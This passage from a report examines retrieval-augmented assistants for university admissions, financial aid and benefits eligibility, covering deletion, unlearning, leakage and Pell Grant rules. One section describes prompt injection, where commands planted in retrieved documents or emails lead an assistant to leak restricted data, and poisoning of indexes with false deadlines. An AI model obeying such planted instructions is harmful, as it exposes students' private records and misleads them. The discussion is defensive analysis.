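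That system controls which adapter answers, but not what the adapter has learned. If an aid officer loses the right to see one file, the university has to retrain the adapter or take away her access to all of it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that adapters for each permission level scale poorly when permissions change. Adapters could suit a few stable groups, such as staff and students, but they are a poor way to protect individual records.

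Permission checks on retrieval control what goes into the prompt, but they can't remove anything the generator memorized in its original training. A university that fine-tunes its generator on aid files would create the same risk for those files, however good its retriever.

### Deleting a record

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organization to correct their data (Article 16) and, in many cases, to erase it (Article 17). Germany's data protection authorities (the DSK) applied these rules to retrieval in *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). They note that an organization can easily update, delete and disclose data in a vector database, but not information that a model has learned. They also warn that adding retrieval doesn't make an unlawfully trained model lawful.

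When someone deletes a chunk, many vector databases only mark the entry as deleted and leave its vector on disk, to keep searches fast. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 Wikipedia records from ChromaDB, a popular vector database, using its normal delete command. Searches no longer returned the records, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file.

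A model can be trained to reconstruct some of the original text from a vector. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of locations from the deleted vectors of 98 biographies. Some of these could have been guesses based on similar records, so the team also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered identifying details from nine. The method recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, probably because it had not been trained on medical shorthand.

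An attacker would need the storage files to recover deleted vectors, so the risk comes more from insiders and stolen backups than from students using a chatbot. The risk lasts as long as the files do. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to 0%. They warn that an ordinary database may also leave a deleted key on disk. For a small collection, it is simpler to rebuild the index from the remaining documents. The operator should then erase the old index from the server, and copies in backups will disappear when the backups expire.

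The builders also have to find copies outside the index. If they log every prompt to trace errors, the log contains each retrieved passage. Stored answers and test questions may contain the same facts. Logging a chunk's identifier and version instead of its text avoids most of this duplication, although students' questions can contain personal data too. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), a law firm's summary of the German guidance and related European advice, lists minimal logging and replacing names with codes among the possible safeguards.

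If a record is in a model's weights, there is no separate entry to delete. Machine unlearning tries to remove its influence by further training. A simple version takes steps of the form

θ ← θ + η ∇L_forget(θ) − η λ ∇L_keep(θ)

L_forget is the model's prediction error on the record, and L_keep is its error on material it should retain. The first gradient makes the record harder for the model to reproduce, the second preserves its performance on the retained material, and λ balances the two.

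In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Models that had passed a deletion audit produced the supposedly forgotten content again after their weights were rounded to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. Rounding to 8 bits did not bring the content back. None of the seven methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding, so Khan and Sohel propose a new one that accounts for this rounding during training.

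Rounding probably explains the result. If 4-bit values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are about 0.13 apart. Unlearning might move a weight from 0.30 to 0.33, but both numbers round to 0.33, so compression undoes the change. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.008 apart and the change survives. Real formats space their values less evenly, but rounding can still undo the change. An audit should therefore test the compressed model that people will use.

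The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that RING also lacks such guarantees.

A university's training set is small enough to allow a more reliable option, which is to discard the fine-tuned weights, remove the record and train again from the original model. For a collection the size of USP's, that would take about half an hour of computing, by the earlier estimate. The new model can't have learned the record unless the same information was in another document or in the original model. But the university would have to test the model again after every deletion request, while deleting a chunk affects only answers that might have used it.

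### What leaks, and how much

A fine-tuned model can leak confidential information in paraphrase as well as word for word. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a model can disclose an internal policy this way, even during ordinary work such as drafting an email. They cite earlier studies in which larger models memorized more of their training data. An output filter can look for phone numbers or diagnoses, but it can't determine whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read.

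Liu and colleagues used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers to measure leaks from retrieval systems. The models were allowed to use some documents to answer questions but not to quote them. Without safeguards, the models copied 20-token passages from these documents in 64–89% of cases. A filter that removed matching runs of eight words cut this to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model and 31.7% from another.

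Preventing quotation helps a publisher protect its books, but it doesn't keep a student's family income confidential, because a paraphrase reveals the same number. The study shows that an output filter can't replace a permission check, but not which design leaks more, because it didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same documents.

Published defences are also probably weaker than they look. Of the 118 papers in the survey, 108 reported an improvement, but 51 allowed the attacker only one question and 11 allowed several questions with feedback. Only 16 considered attacks by authorized users, such as an aid officer who looks up far more files than the job requires.

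The defences also have drawbacks. In one system, discarding passages outside a certain range of similarity to the question reduced copying but also lowered the score for overlap with reference answers from 0.39 to 0.13. Another filter blocked attempts to extract data when they were in English but missed 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% of those in Swahili. A Brazilian university should test its safeguards in Portuguese before relying on results in English.

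*Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) argues for protecting data before indexing, since later filters can't remove every risk once a raw document has reached the model. The DSK likewise advises removing or anonymizing personal data that the system doesn't need. Past decisions on grant appeals, for example, can show how the rules work without anyone's name. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that one such method still left leak rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on company emails. It also reports that masking names can reduce the share of relevant passages found by as much as 35%.

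Masking doesn't help when a student asks about her own application. Instead, a program can use her login to fetch one row from the student records system, then delete it from the prompt's temporary storage afterwards. The record never has to enter the search index.

### Approved answers and limits on topic

Staff can also control which documents the assistant uses for a question. Marburg's assistant, Marcel, has a list of 36 common questions linked to documents rather than prepared answers. For example, "Which language certificates are accepted?" links to the admission requirements and three pages on proving English or German. The generator then writes an answer from the current text. Trienes and colleagues combine these links with ordinary search results, so a poor match to one of the 36 questions doesn't exclude other documents.

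*URAG* (Nguyen and Quan, 2025) describes an admissions chatbot at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology that compares each question with a list of stored questions. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the chatbot returns the stored answer word for word instead of having a model write one. Otherwise it searches documents, and if that fails, a language model answers from its weights with a warning attached.

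Using a stored answer prevents the generator from inventing a date or dropping a condition, but the program can still choose the wrong answer. Suppose a doctoral student asks, "When must doctoral students prove their English?" The same question about master's students differs by only one word, so the similarity may be above the threshold. She would then get the wrong deadline in official wording. Displaying the matched question above the answer would give her a chance to notice the error.

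Returning an answer word for word also doesn't mean that anyone approved it. Nguyen and Quan start with a list of questions and answers, which can include critical ones, and then use a language model to generate more from the documents. Experts judged their chatbot more accurate than three commercial ones on 500 questions from high-school students, but the comparison covered whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the stored answers contributed. An institution that wants approved answers needs staff to read each one and check it again when the rule behind it changes, which is manageable for a few dozen answers.

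Builders could put the same list in front of a closed-book model, but the list is a small searchable collection, so the institution would be using retrieval for the answers it cares about most.

Limits on topic are easier to write than to enforce. Marcel is prompted to discuss only admission and enrolment, and to ignore what the model learned in training when it answers from documents. In one published conversation, a user asked what a module called Basic Real Analysis covers. Marcel replied that the documents didn't explain this, then listed what such courses typically include, apparently from that training. The list was harmless, but the same behaviour would be a problem in answer to a question about tuition fees.

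A closed-book model can have the same prompt, but retrieval lets the builders add a firmer limit by having ordinary software return a fixed message when the search finds nothing relevant enough. They can also remove a subject from the collection. Staff at Marburg can review whole conversations. During a two-week trial with 27 users, the questions Marcel declined helped the team find gaps in the university's website.

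### The case for keeping private knowledge in a model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) see the documents in the prompt as the weakness. Their method, *Generation-Augmented Generation* (GAG), supplies private knowledge without them. They train a small expert model with 1.7 billion weights on one field's documents, then on questions and answers. For each new question, the expert generates background text, and GAG compresses the expert's internal states from this step into four vectors. A larger model, whose weights never change, receives these vectors with the question.

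Li and colleagues tested GAG on two scientific fields. GPT-4o graded the specialist answers. The last column gives the share of general-knowledge questions answered correctly without documents.

| Method | Catalytic materials | Immunology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.08 | 5.61 | 42.2% |
| Standard retrieval | 6.75 | 6.04 | – |
| Retrieval with a graph of the documents | 6.92 | 6.12 | – |
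| LoRA | 7.92 | 6.72 | 37.7% |
| GAG | 8.40 | 7.19 | 42.4% |

GAG scored best in both fields and didn't damage the larger model's general knowledge. It was also slightly faster than standard retrieval, taking 10.6 seconds per question instead of 11.8. The comparison probably makes GAG look better than it is, because GAG and LoRA were trained on questions and answers from the same benchmarks and the retrieval systems weren't. The graders also rewarded good scientific explanations, whereas a student asking about a deadline needs one exact date.

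Keeping documents out of the prompt doesn't necessarily keep them confidential. GAG's expert model has learned the text, and the study didn't test whether someone could extract it. GAG chooses an expert by the topic of the question, so it would need a separate check on who is asking. Deleting one record would mean retraining the expert. Users would also have no passage to check an answer against. GAG is better suited to a company whose chemists are all allowed to read the same research archive than to a university with thousands of personal files.

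Local fine-tuning makes sense under similar conditions. If all 40 officers in an aid office may read every training document, and the model runs only on the office's own server, the model meets the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose. They also argue that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval does, and they regard retrieval as a complement. An office could train a model on past letters, with the names removed, to teach it to explain decisions, and retrieve each applicant's details from the records system. The office would still have to retrain the model if it found something in a letter that it had to erase.

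### The risk of easy updates

If staff can correct an answer by editing one document, anyone else with permission to edit that document can change the answer too. A false deadline, complete with a working citation, would reach students as soon as the system indexed it. Hundreds of people may be able to edit some page of a university's website, and each of them can influence the answers of an assistant that indexes the site. If the assistant also indexes public forums, so can anyone who posts there.

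Retrieved text can also contain instructions. A language model reads the builders' instructions and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, so it may follow a command that someone has placed in a document or email. Bhatt and colleagues warn that such a command could cause an assistant to include restricted information in a reply to an outsider, and that a person reviewing the reply may not notice. They propose retrieving only material that everyone in the exchange is allowed to see. A malicious email could then still distort the reply, but it couldn't make the assistant reveal restricted information.

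The survey by Liu and colleagues groups technical defences against tampering by the stage at which they act. Some screen documents before indexing, others look for suspicious passages among the search results, and a third group compares answers based on different passages so that one bad document has less influence. These defences work less well against attackers who know about them. One detector missed up to about 96% of false documents from such attackers. Comparing passages is also a weak defence for institutional rules, because often only one document states a particular deadline and there are no others to compare it with.

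Ordinary editorial controls are probably more useful here. The university can index only official sources, limit who may edit them and require a second person to approve changes to deadlines, fees and eligibility. The software can alert the responsible office when a date or amount changes, and keep old versions for staff to restore. The assistant should also be unable to send messages or change records just because a retrieved document contains an instruction to do so.

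False documents in the training data can also affect a closed-book model, but its slow updates give staff more time to catch a false deadline before students see it. If staff miss the error, they have to retrain the model, whereas they can restore the correct version in an index within minutes. A university can get some of both advantages by holding changes to its most important rules for a day while somebody checks them, and letting other changes through immediately.

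## Why eligibility questions need more than the right document

Kuratomi and colleagues gave eligibility for financial aid as their example of a question that demands precision, both in finding the rule and in writing the answer. An assistant can do both well and still give a student the wrong answer. A question about a deadline usually depends on one clause, whereas an eligibility question has up to four parts:

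- the rule in force for the period the person is asking about
- the facts of the person's case
- a calculation that applies the rule to those facts
- sometimes, an official's discretion

Answering an eligibility question means applying the rule for a given year to the student's facts. A retriever can find the rule in the knowledge base, but the facts are in the student's head, on a tax return or in a confidential file. When officials use discretion, they usually replace a figure in the file with one that better describes the student's situation, then apply the same rule.

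### Can I get a Pell Grant for 2026–27?

The Pell Grant is the largest source of grant money for US college students, who usually don't have to repay it. They apply with a form called the FAFSA. In *FAFSA and Student Loan Help Is No Place for AI* (2025), an article from the US think tank New America, a former university aid officer describes asking ChatGPT whether a student whose parents earn $54,000 would get a Pell Grant. ChatGPT based its answer on the Expected Family Contribution, a measure the government had stopped using.

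Retrieval would probably have prevented that mistake. But even with the current rules, the assistant couldn't answer the question, because the question leaves out most of the facts the rules depend on. Federal Student Aid, the US Department of Education office that runs the programme, compares the parents' income with the federal poverty guideline for their family size and state. For 2026–27 it uses figures from 2024. A student with two parents qualifies for the maximum grant if the parents' income is no more than 175% of the guideline. For a student with a single parent, the limit is 225%. The limits for the minimum grant are 275% and 325%.

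Outside Alaska and Hawaii, the 2024 guideline was $20,440 for a family of two, $25,820 for three and $31,200 for four. Those figures give the following results for a full-time student who depends on parents with an income of $54,000:

| Household | Limit for maximum grant | Limit for minimum grant | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents, two children | $54,600 | $85,800 | $7,395 |
| Two parents, one child | $45,185 | $71,005 | Usually $740 or more |
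| One parent, two children | $58,095 | $83,915 | $7,395 |
| One parent, one child | $45,990 | $66,430 | Usually $740 or more |

Four students could type the same sentence, and only two would automatically qualify for the maximum. If the first family had earned $601 more, it would not have qualified automatically either.

Even "earn" is ambiguous. The rule uses adjusted gross income, a line on the tax return that can differ from salary, and adds any foreign earnings the parents excluded from tax. A student who asks in 2026 is also likely to give their parents' 2026 income instead of the 2024 figure the rule requires.

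A full answer needs more facts:

- **Studies:** the student's programme, and any degree the student already has. A bachelor's degree normally rules out a grant.
- **Household:** whether the student counts as dependent on parents, whether the parents are together, the family's size and its state.
- **Money:** whether the parents had to file a tax return, their income, and the savings, investments and other assets that the form asks about.
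- **Costs and course load:** what the college costs, whether the student attends full time, and how much Pell funding the student has already used.
- **Special circumstances:** for example, whether the student is in prison or had a parent who died on active military duty.

Federal Student Aid's *General Eligibility Requirements for Federal Pell Grants* adds exceptions to several of these. Since 1 July 2026, for instance, a student with a bachelor's degree may get a grant for an eligible workforce programme.

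Many of the financial facts go into the Student Aid Index (SAI), which is higher for families who can afford to pay more. Federal Student Aid's *2026–27 FAFSA Form and Pell Grant Eligibility Updates* (2025) announced that from 2026–27, a student whose SAI is at least twice the maximum grant, or $14,790, can't get a Pell Grant. *Pell Grant award amounts remain flat for 2026-27 academic year* (Mueller, 2026) gives the maximum as $7,395 and the minimum as $740.

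For a dependent student who meets the general requirements, the calculation then runs roughly as follows:

1. If a parent died in the line of duty and the student qualifies under a special rule, the grant is $7,395 whatever the SAI.
2. Otherwise, if the SAI is $14,790 or more, there is no grant.
3. If the parents did not have to file a tax return, or their income is within the limit for the maximum, the grant is $7,395.
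4. If not, subtract the SAI from $7,395. If at least $740 remains, that is the grant, to the nearest $5.
5. If less than $740 remains but the parents' income is within the limit for the minimum, the grant is $740.
6. In all other cases, there is no grant.

The college then reduces the grant if it exceeds the cost of attendance or the student is part-time. Step 2 can't exclude anyone who would qualify at step 3, because Federal Student Aid gives those students an SAI of zero or less. The new limit therefore affects students who would otherwise receive the minimum at step 5.

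### Wrong answers from official pages

Federal Student Aid's *Don't Miss Out on Federal Pell Grants* includes an example student called Jonathan, whose married parents have an income of $75,000 and a family of four. His estimated grant is $3,510, which implies a Student Aid Index (SAI) of about 3,885. Jonathan has no assets, but if he inherited $80,000 before filling in the form, he couldn't get a grant. The formula counts 20% of a student's own assets, so his SAI would rise by 16,000 to about 19,885.

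Suppose he asks an assistant, "My SAI is 19,885. Can I still get a Pell Grant?" A good retriever might well return Federal Student Aid's *Student Aid Index (SAI) and Pell Grant Eligibility*, a handbook chapter for 2026–27 that the office last modified in April 2026. According to the chapter, a student whose SAI is too high for a calculated grant can still get the minimum if the parents' income is low enough. Jonathan's parents' income is below their limit of $85,800, so the assistant tells him he qualifies for $740.

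The chapter doesn't mention the new SAI limit, so the answer is wrong even though it is grounded, its citation supports it, and the source is official and current. The chapter refers readers to Volume 7 of the handbook, which includes the limit, but Federal Student Aid (2026) didn't announce the new edition of that volume until 30 July, a month after the award year began. Before then, an assistant would have needed the August 2025 announcement to answer Jonathan correctly.

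Volume 7 can also mislead an assistant because its worked examples use an invented maximum of $7,500 and minimum of $750. In one example, a student with an SAI of 1,004 gets $6,495, whereas the real figures give $6,390. The volume also defines the SAI limit as twice the maximum without giving the amount. An assistant that doubled the invented maximum would get $15,000 and wrongly accept a student with an SAI of 14,900. The examples include clear warnings, which a capable generator should account for if they are in the same chunk as the figures.

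How a limit is written also affects how long a page stays correct. Mueller notes that Congress could still change the maximum for 2026–27. If Congress did, a page that gives the limit as $14,790 would be out of date, while one that gives it as twice the maximum would still be correct. But the assistant would have to find the new maximum on another page and double it.

Other conditions may be missing from both chapters. North Dakota State University's page *Important Changes for 2026-2027* lists another new one, which is that students can't get a Pell Grant if non-federal grants and scholarships cover their whole cost of attendance. A student with a full scholarship could pass every step of the calculation above and still not get a Pell Grant.

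An assistant that searches the open web will find worse sources. *2026–27 FAFSA* (2026), an article on GovernmentGrant.com, gives the maximum as $7,580 and still contains an editor's note to verify all figures before publishing. Its headline closely matches what a student would type, so a similarity search could easily rank it highly. Limiting the collection to official sources would exclude the article but wouldn't fill the gap in the official chapter.

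When a student has already submitted the FAFSA, an assistant should retrieve the student's FAFSA summary rather than the eligibility rules. The government's processing system has determined whether the student is eligible, and the summary shows an estimated grant. An assistant with permission to read the summary could report the result without repeating the calculation, though the college still sets the final amount.

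### When an official can change the answer

Suppose Jonathan's father lost his job in 2026. The form still uses the family's 2024 income, so the calculation may produce a small grant or none. But according to Federal Student Aid's *Special Cases*, an aid officer may adjust the data behind a student's Pell eligibility or SAI to reflect special circumstances. An assistant that answers "no" has applied the rule correctly but hasn't told Jonathan that he can ask for a review, which is what he most needs to know.

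Some eligibility decisions also require the college to judge the facts of a student's case. For example, it must decide whether a foreign degree is equivalent to a US bachelor's degree, and whether a student who has finished the required courses but hasn't accepted the degree still counts as an undergraduate. No document in the collection can settle these cases in advance, so the assistant should explain what evidence the college accepts and refer the student to the aid office.

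Which decisions are calculated and which are left to an official's discretion can also change. Aid officers used to decide whether to count parents' excluded foreign earnings when these would take a family over the limit for the maximum grant. Since 2026–27, the processing system has added those earnings automatically. An assistant using the previous year's handbook would wrongly refer the student to an aid officer.

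### Tests on food assistance

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) measures how well general models handle eligibility questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps more than 37 million people in the United States buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, but states run the programme and some rules vary between them.

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, wrote 459 scenarios with help from SNAP policy experts. Each has an opening question and some background. In one, the client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and the background covers the size of the bonus and how often the client might get one. A second model plays the client and gives these details to the model being tested during the conversation. A third grades the answers against about seven criteria per scenario. The score is the share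 of all criteria that the tested model meets, and the published results come from a random subset of 230 scenarios.

Vals AI tested twelve models with and without web search, and with one answer or a longer conversation. It has also archived an earlier version of the benchmark, which gave different results. For the same twelve models, the averages were:

| Condition | Earlier version | Version 1.1 |
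|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| One answer with web search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with web search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

In version 1.1, conversation raised the average score by 24.5 points, while search raised it by 4.5. A model that can't find out the size of the bonus can't give a personal answer, however many pages it finds. Search also lowered some scores. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 57.2% of the criteria in conversation without search and 53.8% with it.

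However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the version. In Vals AI's earlier version, conversation and search were almost equally useful, adding 7.6 and 6.9 points respectively. The results from both versions support giving an assistant a way to collect facts, but neither version provides a reliable estimate of how much this improves its answers.

Searching more didn't reliably help either. Kimi K2.6 averaged about 58 searches per question in conversation and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 19 and scored 68.1%. The experts found that models had particular trouble with local office procedures, recent changes in the law, and questions that combined several rules. The first two are problems with finding the current rule, and the third is a problem with the calculation.

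Newer models do better. By 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. Vals AI tests newer models only in conversation with search, so their results can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of search. Claude Opus 5 needed about 30 minutes of working time per test. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% in under three and a half minutes, which is closer to the wait that someone asking about a benefits letter on their phone could tolerate.

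A model that scores 76.9% may give fewer than three in four clients a fully correct answer. If a scenario has seven criteria and the model meets each with an independent probability of 0.769, it meets all seven in 0.769⁷ ≈ 16% of cases. The real share is probably higher, because a model that applies a rule correctly tends to meet several criteria at once. Some criteria also matter much less than others, such as one that gives credit for warning that large balances on a benefits card may attract thieves.

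### How far the benchmark applies

The grading probably makes the models look worse than they are. Vals AI compared its grader, Claude Opus 4.7, with human experts on 124 criteria from 20 answers, and they agreed on 80.6%. The published breakdown covers 122 of these. The grader failed 15 of the 82 criteria that the experts had passed, and passed seven of the 40 that they had failed. If p is the share that experts would pass, the grader's expected score is

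(67/82) · p + (7/40) · (1 − p)

An average score of 58.4% gives p ≈ 64%, and the leader's 76.9% gives about 93%. The 93% figure is too uncertain to rely on, because all 20 answers came from one model, GPT-5.5, and a better model may make different kinds of mistakes. Still, the leader's true accuracy could be well above its score.

The simulated client may have had the opposite effect. Vals AI published one full conversation, about how long unused benefits stay on a card in Missouri after a person stops being eligible. Its instructions to the client included the expected answer, along with points such as the notice the state must give before removing benefits. The client then asked about that notice and several other details, while the model under test asked no questions.

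A real person wouldn't know which details to ask about, so some of the gain from conversation may come from a well-informed client leading the model towards the grading criteria, rather than from the model asking good questions. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happened. Vals AI could test it by rerunning the scenarios with a client who is given only the personal facts.

The Missouri case also shows the main reason these results don't transfer directly to an institutional assistant. States can remove benefits 274 days after the household last used its account, or 274 days after each deposit. The model found this federal rule but couldn't find which option Missouri used, partly because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. Its answer included this limitation and advice to plan for the stricter option, which was the right one, but met only three of the five criteria.

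An assistant run by the state could have those memos in its collection. Vals AI recommends such assistants, limited to one state or one part of the process, but tested only searches of the open web. The low scores are therefore evidence against relying on a general chatbot for benefits advice, but much weaker evidence about an assistant with a complete and current set of the agency's own rules.

### What changes when the model gets the rules

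The Open Data Institute's test of general models in Britain found similar problems. According to Computer Weekly, many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on less common questions. One model wrongly advised that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Another wrongly excluded people who already received other benefits for a child from Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

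Long answers were another problem, because they buried the key facts or went beyond the official information. The institute also found that smaller models often did about as well as larger ones at a lower cost.

Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes how Georgetown University researchers tested models with and without official documents on SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o, so the exact scores are out of date, but the contrast between two of the experiments is still useful.

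In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o to fill in a fixed template with the SNAP rules of Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without documents, it got none of the income or asset limits right. With passages from the state manuals, it got all but one category right in each state. The Georgia passages didn't include how long a household stays approved, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving the field empty.

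The other experiment asked for explanations. GPT-4o received passages from the official manuals and answered 19 prompts for each programme in each state, 228 in all. Two reviewers, who weren't experts in the state policies, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Averaged over the states, the results were:

| Programme | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Medicaid | 4.6 | 2.6 |

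Most of what the model wrote was true, but it left out conditions that applicants need to know. None of the answers about SNAP in Michigan scored 4 or 5 for completeness. When the team asked who is eligible in Georgia, the model listed an age range of 53 to 59 and voluntary enrolment in a work programme. It had apparently taken conditions from one section of a 495-page manual and presented them as the rules for everyone.

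The template probably explains much of the difference. It listed the fields to fill, so the model could search for each one. An applicant who asks "Am I eligible?" doesn't supply such a list, and neither do the retrieved passages. An aid office could write a list for Pell Grants, with a field for each fact and limit, and have the assistant check that every field has a value before it answers. This check could catch the answer that misled Jonathan, but only if the office included the SAI limit in the list.

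### Vetted answers and human staff

New America published its article after reports that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency wanted to replace call centre staff for federal student aid with a generative AI system. The article argues that students should get answers vetted by an aid office, and that people should handle the remaining questions. The former aid officer had helped set up a chatbot that gives vetted answers at the University of California, Los Angeles.

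The Pell example supports much of this argument. Students don't know which facts matter, so they ask questions that nobody could answer as written. Staff can ask for the missing details, and might learn in passing that a parent has just died or lost a job. New America also argues that when staff make a mistake, the office can trace and correct it, but a student who isn't an expert is unlikely to notice a chatbot's wrong answer.

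Its evidence about AI is weaker. One wrong answer from ChatGPT in early 2025 shows that errors happen, but not how often. The article also cites a BBC test of how well chatbots summarized news, which is a different task. A newer model with the current handbook in its prompt might have asked about the student's family before answering.

Vetted answers can explain that a grant depends on family size, but they can't work out one family's result. They also need upkeep, as the Los Angeles colleges found with their hand-maintained chatbot library. Referring every personal question to staff works only if students can reach them. Vals AI reports that callers to state SNAP offices routinely wait more than an hour. Waits at an aid office may not be much shorter at the start of term.

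### Letting a calculator decide

An alternative, called "rules as code", is for a government or institution to write its rules as a program as well as in prose, so that computers can apply them consistently. In an assistant built this way, the language model asks for the facts, the program determines the result, and the model explains it. For the $54,000 question, the model would ask how many parents and children there are, where the family lives, and what income appears on the 2024 tax return. The program would compare that income with the right limit and return $7,395, along with the step that produced it.

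Staff can test such a program much more thoroughly than a language model. They can check that a two-parent family of four automatically gets the maximum grant with an income of $54,600 but not with $54,601. They can also check that step 2 stops a student with an SAI of 14,790 but not one with 14,789. The same facts always give the same result. When the government changes the maximum grant, staff change one number and rerun the tests.

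Much of this already exists for Pell Grants. The processing system applies the rules to every FAFSA, and Federal Student Aid offers an online estimator for students who haven't applied yet. A college could therefore skip writing its own calculator and have its assistant explain the estimator's questions and send students there. Benefits such as SNAP are harder. According to the Digital Benefits Network, no US government agency had published its eligibility code as open source at the time of its report, so outside developers have to write their own version and keep it consistent with the official one.

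The Georgetown team also tested whether a language model could write the program. It gave GPT-4o the section of Georgia's manual that covers which SNAP applicants must register for work, and tried three methods. A short instruction produced code that ran unreliably and gave wrong results. Detailed instructions produced better code, but its results were only partly correct. In the third method, the model summarized the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the program, and then wrote the code, which didn't run.

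Working in stages let early omissions carry through to the end. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register, but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The outline then treated every carer as exempt, whoever they cared for. A program can run without errors and still lack an exemption, even though current models write far better code than GPT-4o did. The team had no test cases written by policy experts, and an institution would need them whichever model or person wrote the code.

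A calculator can also give a wrong result if the model misreads the facts. A student with divorced parents might type "there are four of us" and give both parents' incomes, while the form counts only one parent's household. In one of Federal Student Aid's examples, a student called Taylor has divorced parents and a family size of two. The assistant should therefore show the student every value it will use and ask for confirmation before it runs the calculation.

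The calculator doesn't receive every fact that affects eligibility. Students can't indicate on the FAFSA that they plan to enrol in an eligible workforce programme, so the college has to enter this itself. The calculator could therefore give a negative result for a person with a bachelor's degree, even though the college could correct it. Similarly, the calculator can only use the income it is given, and an aid officer may later use their discretion to replace that figure.

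New America and supporters of rules as code both want to keep the language model from deciding who is eligible. They disagree mainly about whether staff or software should collect the facts and do the arithmetic. For Pell Grants, software is well suited to the arithmetic, while staff should decide cases such as a recent job loss or a foreign degree. Vetted text can cover general questions, such as how to apply.

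The evidence doesn't yet show how well that division would work in practice. New America draws on one officer's experience, and the Georgetown team tested whether a model could write a calculator but not whether applicants got better answers from one. An aid office could compare the approaches using a few hundred past enquiries for which it knows the final decision. It would need to count both the wrong results from each approach and the enquiries passed to staff, because an assistant could avoid eligibility errors by referring everyone to the aid office.

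## What wrong answers do to people's decisions, and who answers for them

An aid office that tested an assistant on past enquiries with a known final decision would miss almost all the students who were wrongly told "no" and believed it. They probably didn't apply, so the office never made a decision that could expose the error.

A wrong "yes" is easier to find. If an assistant tells a student like Jonathan that he qualifies for $740, he applies, the college turns him down, and he may complain. He has wasted some time and perhaps planned around money that won't arrive. The harm is greater when an agency pays first and checks later, because it can demand the money back and may suspect fraud. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false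 accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. That system wasn't a chatbot, but anyone who claims a benefit on a chatbot's bad advice could come under similar suspicion.

A wrong "no" from an assistant would usually cost an eligible Pell applicant at least $740. Officials also refuse people wrongly. Federal figures cited by Magesh and colleagues put the share of SNAP denials that were incorrect at 44%, although the measure seems to include procedural mistakes, so some of those households may not have been eligible. But an official's refusal leaves a file that an auditor can reopen, and there is no such file when an assistant discourages someone from applying. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, puts unclaimed benefits in the United States at more than $228 billion a year. Chatbots probably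 explain little of that, but it shows how much people can miss out on without anyone recording a mistake.

Complaints therefore give an office a distorted picture. Suppose 1,000 students ask about a grant and 400 of them are eligible. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time for both eligible and ineligible students gives 60 wrong "yes" answers and 40 wrong "no" answers. The office sees 60 rejected applications and makes the assistant stricter. If this halves the wrong "yes" answers to 30 but doubles the wrong "no" answers to 80, complaints fall by half while total errors rise from 100 to 110. To find the hidden errors, staff would have to read a sample of the "no" answers in the log. If applying is free, the assistant can also encourage students to apply even when it tells them "no".

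### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Some institutions hope to limit the harm by having a trained person check an assistant's answers before anyone acts on them. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how people use such answers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for benefits but don't decide their cases. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The questions were difficult because the researchers based them on common errors in real SNAP cases.

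A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% of those each person saw were correct.

| Quality of suggestions | Suggestions correct | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 49% |
| Low | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
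| High | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the low-quality suggestions helped on average. But caseworkers with nearly perfect suggestions did only three points better than those with medium-quality ones, and at least 20 points worse than if they had copied every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

The caseworkers also accepted suggestions that they should have rejected. For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare people who saw a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. If n is the accuracy with no suggestion, c with a correct one and w with a wrong one, a chatbot helps on average when its own accuracy a satisfies

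a · c + (1 − a) · w > n, or a > (n − w) / (c − w)

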